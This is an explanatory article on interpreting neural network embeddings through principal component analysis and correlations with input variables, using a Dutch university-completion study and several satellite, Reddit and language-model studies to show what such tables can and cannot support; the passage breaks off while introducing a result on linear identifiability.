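# Explaining learned embeddings by principal components and their correlation with input variables: what the analysis can and cannot show

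## How the analysis works, from embedding to table of correlations

Principal component analysis (PCA) of embeddings is a way of explaining what a trained neural network has learned. The network turns each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then turns the embedding into an output such as a probability. An embedding may have sixteen entries or several thousand, and none are labeled, so nobody can read it directly. PCA compresses each embedding into a few new numbers, and the analyst names each of these by checking which known properties of the inputs correlate with it.

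The result is a post-hoc explanation, meaning an account of a model made after training and without changing the training. In *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026) see this as the advantage of post-hoc methods in general, because the model keeps its structure and so loses no accuracy.

The running example is a sociological study, *Beyond Parents?* (Garcia-Bernardo, Jaspers and colleagues, 2025), which used Dutch administrative records to predict from a child's circumstances at age 11 or 12 whether the child would complete university by 24 or 25. One of its models was a graph neural network, which combines a child's own record with the records of parents, relatives, classmates and neighbours. The network's last layer produces an embedding of each child, and a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) turns the embedding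 into a prediction. The study ran a PCA on these embeddings to find out what the network had learned.

### From embeddings to components

The analyst picks a layer, passes $n$ inputs through the trained network and saves the $p$ numbers that the layer produces for each. This gives a table with $n$ rows and $p$ columns, in which row $i$ is the embedding $h_i$. The analyst then subtracts each column's mean from that column (centring). Many analysts also divide each column by its standard deviation (standardising), so that a coordinate does not dominate the result just because its numbers are large.

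The covariance matrix $S$ records how the coordinates vary together. Its entry for coordinates $j$ and $l$ is

$$S_{jl} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (h_{ij}-\bar h_j)(h_{il}-\bar h_l).$$

The diagonal of $S$ holds the variance of each coordinate. An off-diagonal entry is positive when its two coordinates tend to rise together. If the analyst has standardised the columns, $S$ is the correlation matrix, with ones on the diagonal.

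Now take any direction in embedding space and write it as a vector $a$ of length 1. The variance of the data along that direction is $a^\top S a$. (Without the restriction on length one could inflate the variance at will by making $a$ longer.) Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, show that the direction with the most variance must satisfy

$$S a = \lambda a .$$

A vector with this property is an eigenvector of $S$, and the number $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue, which here equals the variance along the vector. A $p \times p$ covariance matrix always has $p$ eigenvectors at right angles to one another. The principal components $a_1, a_2, \dots, a_p$ are these eigenvectors, sorted from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. The entries of $a_k$ are its component weights. Many authors call these weights "loadings", but others use that word for a rescaled version, which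 in a standardised analysis gives the correlations between coordinates and components, so the term is best avoided.

The score of input $i$ on component $k$ is its position along that direction, and the explained variance of the component is its share of the total:

$$z_{ik} = a_k^\top (h_i - \bar h), \qquad \text{explained variance of component } k = \frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_p}.$$

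The analyst keeps the first few components and drops the rest. No other linear reduction to the same number of dimensions leaves a smaller squared error. According to the course notes of SOCR, a statistics teaching project at the University of Michigan, this optimality is all that PCA offers. The guarantee covers how well the components approximate the data, not whether they are meaningful.

Meaning has to come from a further step. In ordinary uses of PCA that step is easy, because the coordinates are things somebody measured. Jolliffe and Cadima analyse nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth. All nine have weights of the same sign on the first component, so they call it overall size. On the second, the length measurements have the opposite sign from the heights and widths, so that one is an aspect of shape. The coordinates of an embedding have no such names, and a list of weights on coordinates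 1 to 16 would mean nothing to anyone. So the analyst brings in an outside variable $x$, usually one of the network's inputs, and computes its Pearson correlation with the scores:

$$r(z_k, x) = \frac{\sum_i z_{ik}\,(x_i-\bar x)}{\sqrt{\sum_i z_{ik}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}} .$$

The scores already have mean zero, which is why no mean appears beside $z_{ik}$. The value runs from $-1$ to $1$. Repeating this for every retained component and every variable of interest fills the table. Part of the one that Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues obtained looks like this:

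| Component | Explained variance | Some of the largest correlations with measured variables |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.6% | household income rank −0.53, father has a university degree −0.52, mother has a university degree −0.51 |
| 2 | 15.5% | Dutch background −0.63, migration generation 0.62 |
| 3 | 6.0% | special education 0.40, male −0.30 |

The overall sign of a component is arbitrary, because if $a$ solves the eigenvector equation then so does $-a$, and the software determines which one is returned. The minus signs in the first row therefore do not mean that income counts as a disadvantage in the network. Only the pattern of signs within a component is meaningful. University completion correlates at −0.38 with component 1, the same sign as income, so richer households and eventual graduates tend to lie towards the same end.

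### A small example by hand

Suppose an embedding has only two coordinates, each with variance 1, and their covariance is 0.95. (SOCR uses the same matrix for the heights of twins.)

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.95 \\ 0.95 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues solve $(1-\lambda)^2 - 0.95^2 = 0$, so $1-\lambda = \pm 0.95$, and therefore $\lambda_1 = 1.95$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.05$. The corresponding directions are $a_1 = (1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $a_2 = (1,-1)/\sqrt2$, so an input's scores are the sum and difference of its centred coordinates, each divided by $\sqrt2$. Component 1 explains $1.95/2 = 97.5\%$ of the variance. An input whose centred embedding is $(1.2,\ 0.8)$ has scores $2.0/\sqrt2 = 1.41$ and $0.4/\sqrt2 = 0.28$.

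The analyst names each component by its correlations with the input variables. Suppose household income, standardised to variance 1, has covariance 0.6 with the first coordinate and 0.5 with the second. Its covariance with the scores on component 1 is $(0.6+0.5)/\sqrt2 = 0.78$. Dividing by the standard deviation of those scores, $\sqrt{1.95} = 1.40$, gives a correlation of 0.56. For component 2, the same steps give $0.071/0.224 = 0.32$. The analyst would name component 1 "income".

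But another variable, such as class size, could have a covariance of 0.3 with the first coordinate and 0 with the second. Its correlation would then be only 0.15 with component 1 but 0.95 with component 2. The embedding would account for 92% of the variance in class size, nearly all of it through component 2, which has only 2.5% of the embedding's variance. This can happen because a correlation divides out the spread of the component's scores. A component that explains much of the embedding's variance therefore need not correlate strongly with an input variable, and one that correlates strongly need not explain much of the variance.

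### The choices behind the table

Before running the analysis, the analyst must choose the layer, the sample of inputs, whether to standardise, how many components to keep, and which variables to correlate with them. Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues took the last layer, used every student in the dataset, standardised, and kept three components. The sample matters because variance depends on the data as well as the network, so the same network run on a different mix of children would yield different components. Their table also has rows for the outcome and for specific migration backgrounds, including some that the model did not receive as inputs, and the entries stop at a correlation of about 0.3.

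There are three usual rules for choosing the number of components, $k$. The simplest is to keep components until they jointly explain a preset share of the variance. Jolliffe and Cadima call 70% a common but subjective cut-off, while SOCR gives 80% or 90%. The second rule, the scree test, is to plot the eigenvalues in order and stop at the bend where the curve flattens, though real curves are often smooth and different readers see the bend in different places. The third is to keep every component with an eigenvalue above 1. This makes sense only for standardised coordinates, whose eigenvalues average exactly 1, so that a component is kept if it holds more variance than a single coordinate does. Critics say this rule keeps too many components.

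The rules for choosing how many components to keep can disagree even on small problems. SOCR's worked example uses six clinical and imaging measures from 33 participants in a Parkinson's disease study. The standardised components explain 53.3%, 20.4%, 9.5%, 7.0%, 5.4% and 4.5% of the variance. A 70% threshold keeps two components, an 80% threshold three and a 90% threshold four. The eigenvalue rule keeps two, and a comparison with randomly shuffled data keeps one.

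Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues give no rule for keeping three components. Their final network had a hidden dimension of 16. If all sixteen standardised coordinates entered the PCA, the eigenvalues sum to 16 and the third is about 0.96, so the eigenvalue rule would have excluded the component that correlates with special education and gender. An 80% threshold would also have excluded it, while a 90% threshold would have required at least one more component. This doesn't make three a bad choice, but it does mean that the number of rows in such a table depends partly on the analyst's choice of rule.

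### Where the method came from

The statisticians Karl Pearson and Harold Hotelling developed PCA in the early twentieth century, and researchers began applying it to the insides of neural networks in the late 1980s. One of them, Jeffrey Elman, described the procedure in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (1991) almost exactly as analysts follow it now. The steps are to freeze the weights, run the training set through the network, save the activations of the hidden units (the units between input and output), and find the eigenvectors of the activations' covariance matrix.

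Elman's network had 70 hidden units and was trained only to predict the next word of a sentence. Elman named components by watching how the network's state moved along them during a sentence, without a table of correlations. The second component separated sentences with singular subjects from those with plural ones until the main verb arrived. Differences between kinds of verb appeared in the plane of components 1 and 3, and the nesting of relative clauses appeared in the plane of components 1 and 11, though few analysts today would look as far down as the eleventh. Elman also warned that PCA is linear, while the network's next layer may combine the components non-linearly, in which case PCA gives an incomplete picture.

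*Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, by Shultz and Elman, reports that Sanger argued in 1989 that neither activations nor weights are informative enough alone, since a large activation matters little if its outgoing weight is tiny. Sanger therefore analysed "contributions", each of which is a unit's activation times its weight to an output times the sign of the correct answer. Shultz and Elman extended this method to networks with connections that skip layers. They kept components with eigenvalues of at least 1 and then applied the scree test.

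Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane soon pointed out, in *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*, that standardising defeats the purpose of Sanger's method. A connection weight is a constant multiplier on its column of contributions, so dividing the column by its standard deviation cancels the size of the weight. They compared standardised and unstandardised contributions on the same problems, leaving out Sanger's sign factor. In one problem, the network had to give one answer when exactly one of two numbers $x$ and $y$ was large, and the other answer otherwise. With the covariance matrix (unstandardised), the largest component (44.3% of the variance) separated the two answers, and the next two followed $x$ and $y$. With the correlation matrix (standardised), $x$ and $y$ came first and the answer dropped to third. Standardising therefore changed what appeared most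 important to the network. Shultz and colleagues preferred the covariance matrix because its results were clearer and reflected the sizes of the weights. That argument does not apply directly to a PCA of plain embeddings, which leaves out the weights to the next layer whether or not the analyst standardises.

### Three claims that one table may seem to support

If component 1 correlates with household income in the finished table, the claim that the network "has learned" income can mean at least three things.

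The weakest interpretation of the table is that the embedding contains information about income, so one can estimate income better with the embedding than without it. The table supports this directly, since a correlation of −0.53 means that the score on component 1 accounts for about 28% of the variance in income rank. The table does not show how the information got there, because income is correlated with parental education and many other variables. A low correlation is also poor evidence that the embedding lacks information about a variable, as the worked example showed for class size.

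A stronger reading is that the component is a natural unit of the model, meaning that the network computes something like "parental background" as a single quantity along component 1. The table supports this reading much less. PCA returns perpendicular directions ordered by variance for any covariance matrix, so finding a component is no evidence that it is a natural unit. Elman's components fit this reading badly, because component 1 helped represent both the kind of verb and the nesting of clauses, and neither of those lay along one component alone.

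The third reading is that the model uses the component to produce its output. The analysis can't establish this, because the output depends on the readout, the later part of the model that turns the embedding into a prediction, and PCA doesn't take the readout into account. If the readout for the two-coordinate embedding subtracts the second coordinate from the first, the output depends entirely on component 2, and component 1 has no effect even though it has 97.5% of the variance.

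Real networks come close enough to this case for the problem to matter in practice. Elman found that the network kept successive relative clauses distinct even though the prediction task did not require it. When Shultz and colleagues trained networks to tell two interlocking spirals apart, the largest component in the one they describe (40.7% of the variance) followed one of the input coordinates, while components 2 and 4 contributed most to separating the spirals. Bullinaria found the same problem in a network of 300 hidden units that converted spelling to sound (*Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, a chapter from the 1990s). The first three components explained only 9.6%, 7.8% and 6.7% of the variance. A plot of the first two put irregular words such as "give" among the wrong vowel sounds, although the network pronounced them correctly. Bullinaria attributed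 this partly to PCA ignoring the output weights, and got a cleaner separation by projecting the activations onto those weights instead.

Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues go from the first reading to the third in a couple of sentences. They write that if one component holds most of the variance and aligns with parental background, this suggests that "parental background is the most important factor shaping the ...". They have better evidence for that conclusion elsewhere in the paper. On a scale where 100% is perfect prediction, adding parental characteristics to a model with basic demographics raised its score from 19% to 32%, and adding every other social context brought it only to about 35%. Their table also gives weak evidence that component 1 matters to the output, since its correlation with university completion (0.38, ignoring the sign) is about as high as that of the network's own yes-or-no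 predictions (0.35). A direct check would have been easy in this model, because the readout is a logistic regression with one weight per embedding coordinate. Multiplying those weights by the component weights (after allowing for the standardising) and summing the products gives exactly how far a step along component 1 moves the prediction.

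## What published analyses of this kind report

In the Dutch study, Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues had records for 188,011 children who finished primary school in the same year, about 38% of whom later completed university (including universities of applied sciences). The appendix describes how the network builds an embedding, lists the correlations for three components, and compares those components with components from two other networks, which is enough detail to check how far the numbers support the conclusion. Recent studies of satellite images, Reddit posts and a language model name their components in other ways, and some run checks that the Dutch study lacks.

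### How the Dutch network builds an embedding

The data form a graph with two kinds of node, children and other persons. Each node starts with a short vector taken from its own record, which includes birth year, gender and migration generation. A child's vector also includes special education, household income and class size, while the vector for any other person also includes income rank and whether that person completed university. Five kinds of link join the nodes: between classmates, from parent to child, from child to parent, between family members, and between neighbours.

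The network then updates every vector twice. In round $k$, each node $v$ first summarises the vectors of the nodes it is linked to, separately for each relationship $s$:

$$h_v^{(k,s)} = \text{AGGREGATE}\left(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in \mathcal N^s(v)\}\right)$$

Here $\mathcal N^s(v)$ is the set of nodes linked to $v$ by that relationship. For classmates the summary is an average. For parents, neighbours and extended family it is the average together with the maximum. The node then combines these summaries with its own previous vector:

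$$h_v^{(k)} = \text{UPDATE}\left(h_v^{(k-1)},\ \bigoplus_s h_v^{(k,s)}\right)$$

The symbol $\bigoplus$ means that the network places the summaries side by side. UPDATE multiplies everything by a matrix of learned weights and sets negative results to zero.

Two rounds let information travel across two links. In the first round a child's vector takes in the parents' education and income, while the parents' vectors take in their neighbours' records. In the second round the child's vector takes in the parents' updated vectors, and information about the neighbourhood comes with them. Information about classmates' parents arrives in the same way, through the classmates. The result is an embedding $h$ of 16 numbers for each child, and the readout is a logistic regression on those numbers:

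$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta \cdot h$$

where $P$ is the predicted probability of completing university.

Many of the variables in the published table are therefore not strictly inputs. For example, Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues calculated the average income rank of parents at a child's school for their simpler models. The graph network received only individual incomes, so it would have had to compute something like the average itself.

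### The first component, line by line

This is the full list of reported correlations for the first component, with their squares added:

| Variable | Correlation | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| First component of a network that includes school data | −0.85 | 72% |
| First component of a network with nuclear-family data only | 0.82 | 67% |
| Household income rank | −0.53 | 28% |
| Father has a university degree | −0.52 | 27% |
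| Mother has a university degree | −0.51 | 26% |
| Neighbours' average education | −0.46 | 21% |
| Spread of neighbours' income ranks | −0.43 | 18% |
| Spread of neighbours' education | −0.43 | 18% |
| Birth year | −0.42 | 18% |
| Average income rank at school | −0.41 | 17% |
| University completion (the outcome) | −0.38 | 14% |
| Father's income rank | −0.36 | 13% |
| Mother's income rank | −0.36 | 13% |
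| Neighbours' average income rank | −0.34 | 12% |
| Highest income rank among grandparents | −0.31 | 10% |
| School-funding weight | 0.31 | 10% |

Household income rank has the largest correlation with the first component of any measured variable, but its linear relationship with the component accounts for only 28% of the component's variance. Since the component has 67.6% of the embedding's variance, income accounts for about 19% of the total through this component. A reader who sees "the first component is parental background and explains 67.6%" might think the figure is about two thirds.

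The squared correlations in the last column can't be added up, because the variables overlap (graduates tend to earn more, for example). Together, the parental variables account for at least 28% of the component's variance and may account for much more. A regression of the scores on all of them at once would show how much, but Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues don't report one.

The paper's main text reports that the component correlates with "parental education and income (51–53%)". Writing correlations as percentages makes them easy to mistake for shares of variance. The 53% is also the figure for household income, whereas the parents' own income ranks correlate at only −0.36. The registers record education for only 54% of the fathers and 62% of the mothers, so the correlations with parents' degrees must either leave out many children or include filled-in values.

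The rows for the average and the spread of neighbours' education carry nearly the same information. Education here is a yes-or-no variable, so if a share $p$ of the neighbours have degrees, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which rises with $p$ until $p$ reaches one half. The median neighbourhood has $p = 0.2$ and the 90th percentile is 0.42, so in most neighbourhoods a higher average means a wider spread. The school-funding weight is the only measured variable with a positive sign. This is not very surprising, because the weight is higher for children of less-educated parents and so should fall as income rises.

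Birth year fits the name "parental background" less well. All these children left primary school in the same year, and the few born in 1997 were in the group because they had repeated a grade. An earlier birth year therefore partly reflects the child's own schooling. Birth year also has a larger correlation with the component than either parent's income rank does.

### The second and third components

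Besides Dutch background and migration generation, the second component correlates with the average funding weight at the child's school (0.46), the size of the municipalities where the school's pupils live (0.46), Moroccan background (0.33) and Turkish background (0.31). Children at one end of this component more often come from migrant families, live in larger cities and attend schools with more disadvantaged pupils. The number of known grandparents correlates with the component at −0.39, presumably because grandparents who live abroad are missing from Dutch registers.

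Father's income rank correlates at −0.36 with both the first and second components. Because scores on different components are uncorrelated, the squared correlations can be added in this case. Each component accounts for 13% of the variance in father's income rank, and together they account for 26%. Calling the first component "parental background" and the second "migration" would hide that father's income rank is equally correlated with both.

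The only measured variables listed for the third component are special education (0.40) and being male (−0.30). The special education difference is larger than it seems, because only 4.3% of the children were in special education, and a correlation with such a rare category stays low even when the groups lie far apart. For a yes-or-no variable with share $p$, the distance between the two group averages, in standard deviations of the score, is $r/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This is $0.40/0.203$, or about 2 standard deviations, for special education, and 0.6 for gender, where the split is almost even. The signs also mean that girls and pupils in special education lie towards the same end, which makes the component hard to name with a single label. Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues don't name it, and their main text interprets only the first component.

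### How stable the components are

The two largest correlations in the table are with components from other networks. Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues trained one network on nuclear-family data, with embeddings of 64 numbers, and another that included school data, with embeddings of 32. The first component of the full network correlates at 0.82 and −0.85 with the first components of these two networks. The difference in sign is again arbitrary. The first components of all three networks rank the children in nearly the same order despite different inputs and embedding sizes, which is good evidence that the pattern is stable and unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

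The 0.82 is weaker evidence that the component represents parental background. The paper cites it as a sign of this because the smaller network received data only on the nuclear family. But in the paper's step-by-step comparison of models, parental data are added to basic demographics such as birth year and gender. If the smaller network belongs to that sequence, it also received some of the child's own characteristics.

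All three networks also learned to predict the same outcome for the same children. The component they share could be close to the predicted chance of completing university. Everything that helps the prediction would then correlate with it, including income, parents' degrees and birth year. The component's correlation of −0.38 with actual completion doesn't rule this out, because the network's predictions are also only loosely related to actual completion. Another row giving the component's correlation with the network's predicted log-odds would have shown how close the component is to the output.

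The later components are less stable. The second component of the full network correlates at 0.77 with the second component of the network with school data, but its only listed match in the nuclear-family network is the fourth component, at 0.37. The full network's third component best matches the nuclear-family network's second, at 0.68. Adding inputs changed the order of the components, so "component 2" doesn't refer to the same thing in every network.

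### What the Dutch study concludes

Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues call parental background the dominant factor, but this claim is about their network's predictions, which are only modestly accurate. The network classifies 70.0% of children correctly, compared with 61.6% for predicting "no university" for everyone. They think part of the family's influence probably operates through schools and neighbourhoods, since richer parents choose better-off ones, and they don't claim that either is unimportant.

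The paper is more careful with its other models. It does not interpret the coefficients of its logistic regression on the raw inputs, because the inputs are highly correlated and include indicators for missing data. A coefficient describes one variable with the others held fixed, and its estimate can be very unstable when other variables nearly duplicate that one. A variable's correlation with a component is more stable because it does not hold the other variables fixed, but for the same reason it can be due to other variables correlated with that one. The paper's reason for not interpreting the coefficients therefore also applies, in a different form, to the table of components.

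### How much of an embedding the chosen variables cover

The closest parallel to the Dutch table is in an ecology paper, *Below-ground Fungal Biodiversity Can be Monitored Using Self-Supervised Learning Satellite Features* (Young, Van Nuland and colleagues, 2026). It predicts the number of fungal species in soil at about 12,000 sites in Europe and Asia from the embeddings of Tessera, a model that turns a year of radar and optical satellite images into 128 numbers for each 10-metre pixel. The paper also correlates the first ten principal components of the embeddings with many climate and soil variables, and gives a confidence interval for each correlation, computed from 2,000 random resamples.

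Temperature appears most clearly on the third component, which has a correlation of −0.78 with the average temperature of the coldest quarter. The first component has a correlation of only −0.30 with annual mean temperature, and −0.38 with soil density and clay content. The first three components together explain 33.4% of the variance, so the third, which is the smallest, explains at most 11%. An analyst who looked only at the first component would have missed most of the temperature signal.

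The table has 23 rows for temperature, and in 21 of them the correlation with the third component is at least 0.49 in size. Annual mean temperature appears twice under different names, with identical correlations, and most of the other rows are averages, maxima and minima of the same monthly records, so these are not 21 separate confirmations. Average vapour pressure, a measure of moisture in the air, also correlates with the component, at −0.73, and the table does not show whether the component reflects warmth, moisture or something related to both. The confidence intervals don't help distinguish these possibilities. Because there are so many sites, the intervals exclude zero even for some correlations of 0.03, which account for less than 0.1% of the variance.

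Young and colleagues claim much less than the Dutch team. They call the correlations "descriptive suggestions" and keep this analysis separate from their predictive model. They also report that the variance is spread across many components, with seven needed to reach half of it and 34 to reach 80%.

Regression can also measure how much of the embedding the known variables explain. Van der Plas, Bakermans and Athanasiadis (2026), in *NeurEO*, did this for AlphaEarth, a Google model that represents each 10-metre pixel with 64 numbers. At 100 sites in the United Kingdom, each 1.28 km across, they compared the embeddings with elevation and nine types of land cover, such as water and trees. A regression on all ten variables explained 46% of the variance in the embedding's coordinates on average.

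The study also used canonical correlation analysis, which looks for weighted sums of the embedding's coordinates that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums of the variables. Ten of the sums taken from the embedding accounted for 60% of its variance. This figure overstates how much of the embedding land cover and elevation explain, because the fit uses the embedding's sums rather than the variables' sums. The embedding's sums are the ten directions most related to land cover and elevation, but they can also carry other information.

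The variables miss some quite specific patterns. One of the 64 coordinates is positive on the northern edges of woodland and negative on the southern edges. A correlation with tree cover at the same pixel would average the two edges and might be near zero. Van der Plas and colleagues found this coordinate only because they compared each pixel with a map of its surroundings. A table of correlations covers only the variables that someone chose to include, in the form they chose.

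They used PCA itself only to measure how many directions the embeddings effectively occupy, with the formula

$$D = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues. $D$ equals 1 if one component has all the variance, and equals the number of coordinates if all components have the same amount. For the British sites it levelled off below 10, out of a possible 64. It rose once they had subtracted the part of the embedding that land cover and elevation explained, so the remaining variation is spread over more directions. They describe the study as a small proof of concept.

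Applying the same formula to the shares in the Dutch study gives about 2, out of a possible 16. The training task probably explains part of the difference. The satellite models learned general-purpose descriptions of land, whereas the Dutch network predicted one yes-or-no outcome, which in the end requires only one direction. A dominant first component may therefore reflect the task as much as the importance of parents.

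### Whether a name holds within smaller groups

A principal component describes variation across the whole sample, and the name given to it may not describe the variation within a subset. Rahman, Barrett and Last (2026) tested this in *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning*, using AlphaEarth embeddings from across the continental United States. In a PCA of a million embeddings, the first component explained 17.6% of the variance and the second 11.5%.

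They named the components using earlier work by Rahman that had matched each of the 64 coordinates to an environmental variable. They called the first component a moisture and vegetation axis because the coordinates with the largest weights on it had been matched to rainfall, evaporation and plant cover. They called the second component temperature.

They then picked 10,000 places and ran a separate PCA on the 100 nearest neighbours of each, an area roughly 25 to 50 km across. If moisture and vegetation were also the main difference within such an area, its first component would point the same way as the national one, and the absolute cosine between them would be close to 1. The average was 0.169, and it rose only to 0.210 with 2,000 neighbours. Two random directions in 64 dimensions would average about 0.10. The paper states 0.125, but its formula gives 0.10, which is also the baseline in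 a later test.

The national names therefore describe differences between regions but are nearly useless for differences within one. Rahman and colleagues point out that the land itself may be partly responsible, since terrain and soil vary over short distances while temperature and moisture vary across a continent. Even so, someone who used the names to interpret two nearby places would go wrong.

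In the Dutch study, the graph network improved most on the simple model for children whose fathers had died or were missing from the registers. For them, the study's main score, where 1 is perfect prediction, rose from 0.17 to 0.25, compared with a gain of about 0.02 for all children. Only about 5% of the children had no known father, so they probably have little influence on components computed from everyone. What the network learned about them is perhaps the most interesting question in the study, and a PCA restricted to those children would be a better way to investigate it.

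### Naming components from extreme examples

When the inputs are texts, there may be no measured variables to correlate with the components. A common alternative is to read the examples with the highest and lowest scores on a component and look for what separates them. Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2026) did this in *The Language of Approval*, a study of which Reddit posts receive many upvotes. They used an existing sentence model to convert posts into 384-number embeddings and kept ten components, which accounted for about 56% of the variance.

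For each component, the researchers took the 30 highest-scoring and 30 lowest-scoring posts. They read these themselves and gave them to GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI. The prompt asked for the three most plausible interpretations, ranked, each with a name of at most five words and a quoted snippet from either end. They report that GPT-5's interpretations matched their own. The first component was named "narrow help-requests vs. broad engagement prompts".

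They then used the scores to predict whether a post would reach the top quarter of its community, controlling for the author's record, the time of posting and other features of the text. An increase of one standard deviation on the first component was associated with 43% higher odds. They conclude from this that posts which invite discussion do better than narrow requests for help. They treat the effect as causal, assuming they have controlled for everything that influences both the wording and the votes.

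The 43% is a finding about the component's score and would be the same whatever the component was called. The advice to invite discussion depends on the name, which has weaker evidence behind it. The name is based on sixty of the hundreds of thousands of scored posts, all taken from the two ends, where any pattern is clearest, so it may not describe the difference between two ordinary posts in the middle. The prompt also asked for three interpretations of every component and gave no option to answer that there was none, so even a meaningless direction would have received a name. Having three interpretations also makes agreement with a human reader more likely.

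Several of the published names describe only one end of a component, such as "event-dated / time-stamped content" for the eighth. A stricter test would be to give people the name and some posts that weren't used to choose it, and see whether they can tell which posts score higher. Goyal and colleagues don't report such a test. They did repeat the regressions on two separate periods of 2020, and the estimated effects correlated at 0.76. This is evidence that the effects are stable, but it doesn't test the names.

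### A first component that was only vector length

The largest component sometimes has a much more mundane explanation than any of the names proposed for it. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) studied how Gemma 3 4B, a small language model from Google, represents contradictions and paradoxes. Lee gave the model 85 short prompts, including "This sentence is false" and coherent statements for comparison, and saved its internal vector of 2,560 numbers just before it began each answer. Lee then ran a separate PCA at each of four depths in the model to see how the vectors were arranged.

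At layer 12, the first component explained 92.2% of the variance. Lee found that it had a correlation of 0.99995 with the length of each vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), so its large share of the variance was not evidence that it reflected the main distinction in the prompts. After Lee rescaled all the vectors to length 1 and repeated the PCA, the first component's share fell to 26.1%.

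If all the vectors point in nearly the same direction, given by a unit vector $u$, but differ in length, then $h_i \approx c_i u$, and subtracting the mean leaves $(c_i - \bar c)\,u$. The first component is then $u$, and the score of input $i$ is $c_i - \bar c$, its length minus the average length. Any input variable that correlates with vector length will also correlate with this component, and the analyst may name the component after that variable.

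In Lee's plots of the first two components, the four types of prompt didn't form separate clusters at any of the four depths. But a linear classifier trained on the layer-12 vectors could tell coherent from incoherent prompts with a balanced accuracy of 0.69, where 0.5 is chance, and at layer 18 the accuracy was 0.79. Lee's explanation is that PCA keeps the directions of greatest variance, which aren't necessarily the most useful for classification.

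Comparing the components with embedding length takes a few lines of code, and standardising the coordinates doesn't remove the need for it. If $h_i = c_i u$ exactly, every standardised coordinate becomes the same list of numbers, up to sign, and the first component explains 100% of the variance. Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues standardised their embeddings but don't report a comparison with length. Their network normalises vectors inside its layers, which may keep the lengths similar. Any difference in length would affect the output because the readout is a weighted sum, so a child whose embedding is twice as long in the same direction gets twice the log-odds.

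## What the mathematics says about the axes

Two trained networks can give the same prediction for every input and still have different principal components. Stretching or tilting an embedding changes the variances that PCA depends on, but the network's readout can compensate so that the predictions stay the same.

### Same outputs, different components

Take a network whose readout is a weighted sum, so that the output for an embedding $h$ is $w^\top h$. Let $A$ be any invertible matrix, meaning one whose effect can be reversed by another matrix, $A^{-1}$. Replace every embedding $h$ by $Ah$, and the readout weights $w$ by $A^{-\top}w$, where $A^{-\top}$ is the transpose of the inverse. The new output is

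$$(A^{-\top}w)^\top (Ah) = w^\top A^{-1}A\,h = w^\top h,$$

which is the old output. But the covariance matrix of the embedding has changed from $S$ to $ASA^\top$, and PCA uses nothing except this matrix.

Suppose the embedding has two uncorrelated coordinates, $h_1$ with variance 9 and $h_2$ with variance 1, and the output is $h_1 + h_2$. The first component is $h_1$, with 90% of the variance. Dividing $h_1$ by nine and multiplying its readout weight by nine leaves the output unchanged for every input, since $9 \cdot (h_1/9) + h_2 = h_1 + h_2$. But the variance of the first coordinate falls from 9 to $9/81 = 1/9$, so the first component is now $h_2$, with $1/(1 + 1/9) = 90\%$ of the variance. If $h_1$ correlated with household income and $h_2$ with special education, an analyst would report that income dominates the first network and special education the second, although both make the same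 prediction for every child.

A suitable $A$ can make any weighted sum of the coordinates the first component. In the earlier two-coordinate example, class size had a correlation of only 0.15 with component 1, although the whole embedding accounted for 92% of class size's variance. A network with identical outputs can have a first component that correlates with class size at 0.96 (the square root of 0.92) and accounts for 99% of the embedding's variance.

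Standardising cancels the ninefold shrinking, as it cancelled the connection weights in Sanger's method, but it doesn't cancel changes that mix coordinates. If the two coordinates are $h_1+h_2$ and $h_1-h_2$, with readout weights 1 and 0, both have variance 10 and their correlation is 0.8. The first standardised component is then their sum, which is proportional to $h_1$ again and explains 90% of the variance. If the coordinates are instead $h_1/9+h_2$ and $h_1/9-h_2$, with readout weights 5 and 4, the output is still $h_1+h_2$, but the correlation is −0.8. The first component is now their difference, which is proportional to $h_2$ and also explains 90% of the variance.

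Standardising also has a drawback, because it can make the PCA results change when the embeddings are rotated. If $A$ is a rotation, it turns the cloud of embeddings without changing its shape, so an unstandardised PCA returns the same scores and variance shares. With $h_1$ and $h_2$ as coordinates, standardising leaves two uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, so no direction has more variance than any other and there is no distinct first component. After a 45-degree rotation, the first component of a standardised PCA has 90% of the variance. The Dutch team standardised, so their components depend partly on how the embedding happens to be oriented relative to its sixteen coordinate axes.

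Real networks have non-linear steps between layers, which rule out some choices of $A$ but allow many others. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) lists several changes that preserve the outputs of a network whose units set negative values to zero. One is to multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, as in the ninefold example. Another is to add a unit with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. Such a unit can have any variance, so it could determine the first principal component without affecting the outputs.

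Braun and colleagues also trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then adjusted its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images together looked like a picture of two elephants. The predicted digit stayed the same for every training image, though the exact probabilities may have changed. For linear networks with one hidden layer, they prove that almost any arrangement of the hidden vectors is compatible with the best possible fit, and that good performance on new data doesn't rule out the strange arrangements.

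### What equal predictions determine

Predictions do put some limits on the embedding. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, study models that choose among several possible answers $y$ with probability

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(f(x)^\top g(y)\right)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\left(f(x)^\top g(y')\right)} .$$

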